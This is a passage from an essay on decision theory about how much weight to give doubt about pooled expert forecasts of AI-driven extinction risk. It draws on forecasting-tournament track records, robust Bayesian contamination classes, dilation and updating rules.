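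The margin of error around a pooled median is even less suitable for setting ε. Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the 2022 tournament noticed that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was only about twice the lower end. One explained that the interval measures uncertainty about the group's median forecast and leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. A thousand forecasters who all made the same mistake could produce a very narrow interval.

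Disagreement between experts doesn't measure ε, because their average can be good even when they disagree widely, and bad even when they agree closely. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement accounts for roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts on the institute's standing panel, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

### Judging how reliable the forecast is

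One could instead set ε from the reliability of the source. Lohn's imaginary expert was 30% reliable, which makes ε 70%, but the 30% was an illustration and nobody had measured it.

Bickel (2017), in *Departing from Bayesian inference toward minimaxity*, turns a judgement about a distribution's reliability into a decision rule. He raises each possible loss to a power Δ (delta), averages the results under the distribution, and takes the Δ-th root. The less reliable the distribution, the higher Δ should be. With Δ = 1, this is ordinary expected loss. As Δ rises, the largest losses count for more, until only the worst outcome the distribution allows matters.

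For the technology, Bickel's rule has the same effect as raising the pooled odds of catastrophe to the power 1/Δ. He suggests Δ = 2 as a moderate default. Odds of 1 to 99 then become about 1 to 10, so one acts as if the risk were 9.1%. Maxmin over the unrestricted class gives the same figure when ε = 8.2%. If the pooled estimate had been 0.01%, however, the same default would give about 1%, and the matching ε would also be about 1%. Bickel favors adjusting very small probabilities by a larger factor because they are especially unreliable. That seems right, but it means one judgement about reliability can correspond to very different values of ε.

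The default of 2 is the harmonic mean of 1 and infinity, the two ends of Bickel's scale, and has no empirical basis.

### How often experts' ranges miss the truth

Past errors look more promising, because one can count them. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, 1986) compared published values of physical constants with later, more precise ones and found that physicists had often understated their errors. In 1941, for instance, Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 16 higher, or four times the stated uncertainty.

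In the 1990s the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter studied errors in measurements and in forecasts of energy use and population. Errors that were large relative to the stated uncertainty were much more common than a bell curve implies, and their frequency fell roughly exponentially with size. An error of at least four standard deviations happens about once in 16,000 cases on a bell curve, but about once in 55 if the frequency falls as e^(−x), where x is the number of standard deviations.

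To get ε from such a record, suppose that experts' 98% ranges miss the truth 12% of the time instead of 2%. (These figures are invented.) If the truth always falls outside the range when the experts' method has failed, then

0.12 = (1 − ε) × 0.02 + ε × 1,

so ε is about 10%. But a method can fail and still produce a range that happens to contain the truth. If that happens half the time, the last term becomes ε × 0.5 and ε is about 21%. So even a precise error rate gives a value for ε only after someone has specified the contaminant.

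It is also unclear which error rate applies to extinction. Physicists measure the same speed of light with better instruments over time, but the risk of extinction changes as people build new things, and nobody will ever publish a corrected value for it. A 1% forecast for a single event also has no range for the outcome to fall outside. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will be compatible with both the 1% forecast and the 25% forecast.

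### The 2022 tournament's resolved questions

The closest thing to a track record for extinction forecasters comes from their answers to shorter-run questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute counts a total of 172 questions, presumably because many of the tournament's 59 questions had several parts or deadlines.

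The forecasters did badly on AI. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the average probability each of the two groups assigned to what happened. The first three rows are standard AI tests covering competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
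| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

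The forecasters did better on questions where not much happened. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical forecaster did not beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. There is weak evidence that the pooled median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

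A good score on questions where nothing changed is poor evidence of accuracy about extinction. A rule that always predicts no change would have assigned human extinction zero probability every year so far and received a perfect score.

The 38 questions also can't determine a failure rate. The institute singles out six results as surprises, four on AI and two on climate technology, which gives a rate of 16%. But the four AI forecasts probably all failed because AI improved faster than people expected. If the surprises in each field count as one failure, there are 2 failures out of 34, or about 6%. With a pooled estimate of 1%, the upper probability is 16.6% at the first rate and 6.8% at the second. Someone could also reasonably say that an outcome isn't a failure if forecasters gave it a 20% chance.

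The record also doesn't show which forecasters to believe about extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so the results don't favour the 1% estimate over the 6% one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes extending track-record methods to long-run questions as an open problem.

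### Errors on the newer panel

The institute's standing panel has mostly repeated the tournament's mistake about AI. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that the leading models had earlier solved three between them, so the jump is less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

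In the spring of 2026, panelists forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. A system reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

In October 2026, panel member Benjamin Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He had expected AI to solve 32% of a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, more than most panelists expected, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters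 were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

These errors mostly point the same way, but there are exceptions. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI development, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. An error rate also depends on who makes the forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Its respondents tended to be junior and to see a high risk of AI catastrophe, so their record wouldn't be a good guide to the superforecasters' errors.

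Being wrong about the speed of AI is also different from being wrong about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on catastrophic risk, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If an expert with those views was certain that progress would be slow and it turned out to be rapid, their estimate would rise by a factor of five. If the same factor applied to extinction, a pooled estimate of 1% would become about 5%.

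So the resolved AI questions are a good reason to raise the pooled estimate or to include a moderately higher forecast in Q, but hardly a reason to give 10% of the weight to certain catastrophe, as the unrestricted class allows. With a 5% forecast as the contaminant and ε = 10%, the upper probability is only 0.9% + 0.5% = 1.4%. But this argument relies on the factor of five, which comes from the same panel, and the panelists might be as wrong about how dangerous rapid progress is as they were about its speed.

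### Measuring people's attitudes to ambiguity

A person's ε can be inferred from their choices, as with the bets on urn B, and economists measure a very similar quantity in experiments. They ask for a *matching probability*, the known chance of winning a prize that a person finds as attractive as winning the same prize if some uncertain event happens. In a 2018 paper, Aurélien Baillon and colleagues showed how to use matching probabilities to measure this quantity without knowing what the person believes about the event.

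The experimenter divides the possibilities into three events, exactly one of which will happen, such as a stock index falling, staying about level or rising. The person gives a matching probability for each event and for each pair of events. Suppose the person uses alpha-maxmin over the unrestricted class, with pooled probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The matching probability for event i is

(1 − ε)pᵢ + ε(1 − α).

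The three pooled probabilities add up to 1, so the average for single events is (1 − ε)/3 + ε(1 − α), and the average for pairs is 2(1 − ε)/3 + ε(1 − α). Subtracting the first from the second leaves (1 − ε)/3, which doesn't depend on the person's beliefs or pessimism. If someone's averages are 30% for single events and 55% for pairs, the difference is 25 percentage points, so ε is 1 − 3 × 0.25 = 25%. Substituting this ε into either average gives α = 80%.

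Baillon and colleagues tried the method on bets about the Amsterdam stock index and put some participants under time pressure. Those participants were less sensitive to differences in likelihood between events, which raises the measured ε, but they didn't dislike ambiguity any more than the others. Time pressure doesn't make the available evidence about the index any worse, so a person's measured ε partly reflects their state of mind.

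In a 2016 paper, Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker reported measuring similar attitudes in a large representative sample of the Dutch public. People tended to avoid ambiguous bets when they had a good chance of winning but often preferred them when winning was unlikely. Maxmin can't produce a preference for ambiguous bets, so the experiments don't clearly support using it for rare events.

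A government might still want to use these measurements. Officials often rely on people's choices to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk of death, and they could treat attitudes to ambiguity the same way. That would respect the public's caution, whether or not the evidence justifies it, but it would also mean taking attitudes measured with small prizes and stock prices and applying them to the end of humanity.

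### Letting the stakes decide

Perhaps no single ε is right for every decision. In *Confidence and Decision* (2013), the decision theorist Brian Hill proposed that a person has a nested series of sets of probability distributions, with the larger sets reflecting only the beliefs the person holds with more confidence. The person applies maxmin to one of these sets, using a larger set when more is at stake.

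Unrestricted contamination classes fit this model because the class for ε = 1% lies inside the class for ε = 10%. Suppose a technology offers a gain equal to 5% of the possible loss. If the possible loss is modest and the analyst uses ε = 1%, the gain must be at least about 2% of the loss, so the analyst allows the technology. If the gain and the loss are both a million times larger and the analyst uses ε = 10%, the gain must be at least about 12% of the loss, so the analyst refuses it. Expected utility would give the same answer in both cases.

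Hill argues that the stakes determine only how much confidence a belief needs before a person acts on it. The person's beliefs, and their confidence in them, stay the same. This is Hill's answer to the obvious objection that belief shouldn't depend on what is at stake, since a catastrophe doesn't become more likely because it would be worse. A criminal court similarly demands stronger proof than a civil court, and nobody concludes that the judges have different beliefs about the evidence.

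This is a good answer to the objection, but Hill's model still doesn't supply a value for ε. How much confidence each level of stakes requires depends on how cautious the person is. If the worst possible outcome determines the stakes, every decision that could lead to extinction has the highest stakes, and the analyst must again choose one ε for all of them. If expected losses determine the stakes, a developer could split a dangerous project into a hundred small steps and ask for approval of each one at a low ε.

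### Reporting the value of ε that changes the decision

An analyst can avoid choosing ε by calculating where the decision changes. A maxmin user allows the technology if the upper probability of catastrophe is below b/(b + L), which is the earlier condition on b/L written as a probability. With an unrestricted class, the upper probability is p0 + ε(1 − p0). Setting the two equal and solving for ε gives the threshold

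ε* = (b/(b + L) − p0)/(1 − p0).

If the gain b is 3% of the loss L, b/(b + L) is 0.03/1.03 = 2.91%. With the pooled estimate p0 at 1%, the threshold ε* is therefore 0.0191/0.99, or about 1.9%. The analyst can tell the government to allow the technology if the government thinks ε is below ε* and to refuse it otherwise.

| Gain, as a share of the loss | ε* if the pool is 0.1% | ε* if the pool is 1% | ε* if the pool is 6% |
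|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.8% | 1.9% | Refuse at any ε |
| 10% | 9.0% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 32.7% | 29.1% |

The threshold is easier to judge when the gain is half the loss. One would then refuse only after giving the pool less than about 70% of the weight, and someone who trusts it that little probably shouldn't use it as the starting point. A threshold of 1.9% is much harder to judge. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1.9%, one would need more than 150 independent and relevant questions with no failures. The tournament has 38 resolved questions, several of which probably share a cause of failure, and none of them is about extinction.

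The threshold also depends on Q. If the highest forecast in Q is q, the denominator becomes q − p0 instead of 1 − p0. With the gain at 3% of the loss and the pool at 1%, ε* is 2.0% when q is 99%, 3.9% when q is 50%, and 38% when q is 6%. An averager with a single contaminant q can use the same formula. An analyst who reports only "1.9%" leaves out the assumption that the highest forecast in Q is 100%.

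Each decision changes at its own value of ε. In the earlier four-state example, a maxmin user with the unrestricted class would fund the safety programme up to a cost of 4 × (1 − ε), so a programme that costs 3 is worth funding until ε reaches 25%. At ε = 5%, that user would fund the programme and refuse a technology whose gain is 3% of the loss. Lowering ε to 1% would change only the decision about the technology.

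## How ε changes when evidence arrives

An analyst who has settled on an ε will sooner or later learn something new, and Bayes' rule then changes ε along with the forecasts. Suppose the evidence is an event E. Updating a mixture (1 − ε)π0 + εq on E gives

(1 − ε′) × π0(· | E) + ε′ × q(· | E), with ε′ = ε·q(E) / [(1 − ε)π0(E) + ε·q(E)],

where π0(· | E) and q(· | E) are the pooled distribution and the contaminant after updating. The same result in odds is

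ε′/(1 − ε′) = ε/(1 − ε) × q(E)/π0(E).

If the contaminant gave E three times the pool's probability, the odds on the contaminant triple.

An unrestricted class includes contaminants that gave E a probability of 1, and they end up with the largest weight:

ε′ = ε / [(1 − ε)π0(E) + ε].

These contaminants can spread their probability in any way over the outcomes compatible with E. Mixtures that give the contaminant less weight after the update are already in the set, because part of the updated pool can always be counted as contaminant. The updated set is therefore exactly an unrestricted contamination class around the updated pool, with this larger ε′.

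Suppose ε is 5%. If the pool gave E a 50% chance, the new weight is 0.05/(0.475 + 0.05) ≈ 9.5%. If the pool gave E only 2.3%, as the superforecasters did for AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the new weight is 0.05/(0.02185 + 0.05) ≈ 70%. Suppose, for illustration, that the pooled risk of catastrophe given E is 10%. The pool's remaining weight is 0.304, so the lower probability is 0.304 × 10% ≈ 3%, and the upper probability is about 3% + 70% = 73%.

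### Contaminants that fit the evidence perfectly

ε grows after a result the forecasters thought very unlikely, when it makes sense to trust them less, but it also grows when nothing surprising happens. Suppose the pool gives each of ten unrelated events a 50% chance. Any particular list of ten results then has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the pool, while the unrestricted class includes a contaminant that gives that exact list a probability of 1. An ε of 5% therefore rises to about 98% whatever the results are. Describing a single result in more detail also raises ε, because the pool gives a detailed description a lower probability than a vague one.

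In this class ε can never fall, so evidence can reduce trust in the forecasters' pooled estimate but never increase it. For example, if the pooled probability of an event E was 97.7% and E happens, ε still rises slightly, from 5% to 5.1%.

Both problems come from Q. The table shows what happens after the 2.3% event if every contaminant in Q gave that event the same stated probability. The last column assumes that Q includes a contaminant under which catastrophe is certain given E.

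| Contaminant's probability for E | New ε | Upper probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| 2.3% | 5.0% | 14.5% |
| 8.6% | 16.4% | 24.8% |
| 50% | 53.4% | 58.0% |
| 100% | 69.6% | 72.6% |

A contaminant that gave E the same probability as the pool leaves ε at 5%, and one that gave E a lower probability reduces ε. The 8.6% in the third row is the tournament experts' average forecast for the same Olympiad result. The experts were far from certain of catastrophe. If they put the risk given E at 20%, using their forecast as the contaminant would give a risk of only 11.6%.

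An analyst could also cap how much better a contaminant may predict E than the pool does. If no contaminant may give E more than twice the pool's probability, the new ε is at most 9.5%. With a cap of ten times, it is at most 34%. A low cap keeps the range narrow but limits how much the pool's failures can count against it. Owhadi and Scovel's example shows the same trade-off between robustness and learning. They say looser classes are brittle because standard sensitivity analysis looks for the worst prior after the data are in.

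### When any result widens the range

Sometimes the range of probabilities widens whatever the evidence turns out to be, and the new range contains the old one. Statisticians call this dilation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman worked out in 1993 which sets of probabilities are prone to it, and later studied it with Timothy Herron.

A fair coin toss is enough to produce dilation in the unrestricted class. With a pooled risk of 1%, the range is 0.95% to 5.95% before the toss and about 0.9% to 10.4% after it, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The analyst can prevent this by requiring every contaminant to treat the coin as fair.

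Dilation can also happen when every member of the set gives the evidence the same probability. Suppose they all give an AI system an even chance of passing some test. An analyst uses a contaminant that puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%, so the overall risk is again 3.45%, but the analyst doesn't know how the test and the catastrophe are related. The contaminant's catastrophes might all happen when the system passes, or all when it fails. After either result, the contaminant's risk could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, and the overall risk anything from 0.95% to 5.95%.

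If the analyst knew that the test was unrelated to the catastrophe, the estimate would stay at 3.45%. It is much harder to assume that AI progress is unrelated to the catastrophe than to assume this about a coin toss, because a more capable system might be more dangerous or might help people prevent disasters.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with a well-known Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. Suppose a government can allow a technology that brings a gain of 5 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it causes a catastrophe. Allowing it is worthwhile if the risk is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. Before the test, the risk is 3.45%, so the government plans to allow the technology whether the system passes or fails. After the test, the upper probability is 5.95%, so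 under maxmin the government refuses, whatever the result.

The reversal happens because the worst contaminant after a pass differs from the worst one after a fail. Before the result is known, a contaminant that makes catastrophe certain after a pass must make it impossible after a fail, and the two cases average out. Afterward, only the case that occurred matters. A government that foresaw this reversal would give up as much as 1.4 units to avoid seeing the result, because allowing the technology has an expected value of about 1.4 beforehand and refusing it is worth nothing.

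Some statisticians respond by looking for a different way to update. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies the opposite of dilation, in which the range narrows, and cites dilation under Bayes' rule as one reason to explore other updating rules. Such a rule would need its own justification, because people who know that the range will narrow whatever they observe could reasonably be asked why they don't narrow it now.

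### Choosing the prior that best predicted the data

Berger and Berliner spent more of their 1986 paper on a different approach, in which the analyst selects the prior in the class that gave the observed data the highest probability. The analyst then updates this prior, called the Type-II maximum likelihood prior, and ignores the others, so there is no range to widen.

This doesn't help much if Q is unrestricted and the evidence is a single event E. All contaminants that assigned E probability 1 tie for the highest likelihood. The rule fixes the contaminant's weight at 70% but leaves the risk anywhere between 3% and 73%.

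The rule does give an answer when Q consists of a few named forecasts, but a small difference between those forecasts can change it. Suppose one forecaster gave the Olympiad result a 50% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe given that result at 25%. Another gave the result a 60% chance and puts the same conditional risk at 1%. The rule selects the second forecaster, and the updated risk is about 4.8%. If the first forecaster had given the result a 61% chance, the rule would have selected them instead, and the updated risk would be about 19%. Predicting a mathematics contest slightly better is weak evidence that a forecaster is right about extinction, and the selected estimate no longer shows that the two forecasters disagreed.

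When the data are about extinction itself, the rule always favours optimists, because if the annual hazard is constant, the prior that best predicts any record of human survival assigns all of ε to a hazard of zero. But, as in the collider case, people could only have observed a record of survival.

The rule also uses the evidence twice, first to select the prior and then to update it, which can make the result look more certain than it is. In *Restricted Type II Maximum Likelihood Priors on Regression Coefficients*, Peña and Berger (2020) restrict which priors the data can select in regression problems. Someone would again have to choose the restrictions for an extinction forecast.

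### Committing to a plan in advance

A government could avoid reversals by choosing a plan before the evidence arrives, with an action for each possible result, and then sticking to it. In the AI test example, it would allow the technology as planned, which seems right because neither result gave it a clear reason to change its mind.

Commitment is harder to defend after a result that casts doubt on the pool. Suppose the gain is 20, the loss is 100, Q is unrestricted, and E is again the 2.3% event. The pooled risk is 10% if E happens and about 0.8% if it doesn't. The table gives each plan's lowest expected utility before anyone knows whether E will happen.

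| Plan | Calculation | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Allow whatever happens | 0.95 × 18.8 − 0.05 × 100 | 12.9 |
| Allow unless E happens | 0.95 × 18.6 − 0.05 × 100 | 12.7 |
| Refuse whatever happens | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to allow the technology even if E happens. Allowing it when E doesn't happen already makes catastrophe the worst outcome, so allowing it after E as well adds nothing to the last term. But if E happens, the upper probability jumps to 73%, and a government that applied maxmin then would refuse. To follow the plan, the government would have to keep giving the pool 95% of the weight when judging the technology, right after the forecasters were badly wrong about AI.

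### When it is safe to choose after updating

In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) asks when someone with a set of priors may reasonably wait for the evidence, update every prior and then apply maxmin. Lim treats choosing a plan in advance as the benchmark because it keeps the original set of priors. Choosing after the evidence arrives is often easier to calculate, but it can bring in beliefs the person had ruled out.

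In Lim's example, a government is considering a policy that researchers have studied in another population. The policy's effect there is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect at home is within 1 of that figure. The government also believes that the average effect at home is zero. Suppose the study will reveal the effect in the other population without error.

Before the study, approving the policy whatever the result has an expected effect of zero under every prior. The lowest expected effect is −3 after a bad result and 1 after a good one. These average −1, so blanket approval now looks worse than blanket rejection. But no prior in the original set combines −3 with 1, because its expected effect before the study would then be −1 instead of zero. A less accurate study lowers the average by less, and a useless one doesn't lower it at all, so better evidence makes blanket approval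 look worse.

Lim's test for avoiding this applies when all the priors give the data the same probabilities. The analyst picks one updated distribution for each possible result and averages them, weighting each by the probability of that result. The set of all such averages must be the same as the original set of priors. Lim calls this property Aumann plausibility and proves that it holds only if every prior gives the same probabilities to whatever the data can reveal. The property also requires the analyst to have a set of permitted views about the rest for each thing the data might reveal, and to allow every combination of those views.

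Suppose every contaminant in the class gives E the same 2.3% chance as the pool does, but can assign any probability to catastrophe once we know whether E happened. Updating then leaves ε at 5%.

| | Probability | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| E happens | 2.3% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| E doesn't happen | 97.7% | 0.75% | 5.75% |
| Weighted average | | 0.95% | 5.95% |

The averages in the last row equal the original lower and upper probabilities, as the test requires. The example with the AI test fails this requirement, because the original risk was exactly 3.45% and the averages run from 0.95% to 5.95%. The unrestricted class doesn't have the required structure either, since its members give E different probabilities.

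Adding every missing combination to the set would make plans and later choices agree. In the AI test example, the government would then use an upper probability of 5.95% from the start and refuse the technology both before and after the test. Lim objects to this when the additions include beliefs about the outcome that the decision-maker had excluded. Here the government had put the risk at 3.45%, and adding the combinations would override that judgement merely because a test was coming.

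Another advantage of sets with the right structure is that, as Lim proves, a more informative experiment is never worth less than a less informative one, even for someone who chooses after updating. Someone with such a set would therefore never pay to avoid free information.

But this structure also prevents the evidence from changing trust in the pool. Lim notes that updating would not change any weights placed on the priors in such a set, because every prior gave the data the same probability. In the table, the forecasters gave E only a 2.3% chance, yet ε is still 5% after E happens. An analyst who thinks the Olympiad result should lower trust in the pool has to use contaminants that gave the result a higher probability than the pool did. Lim's justification for choosing after updating doesn't cover that class, so the analyst must either commit to a plan before the evidence arrives or accept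 that maxmin may later reverse it.
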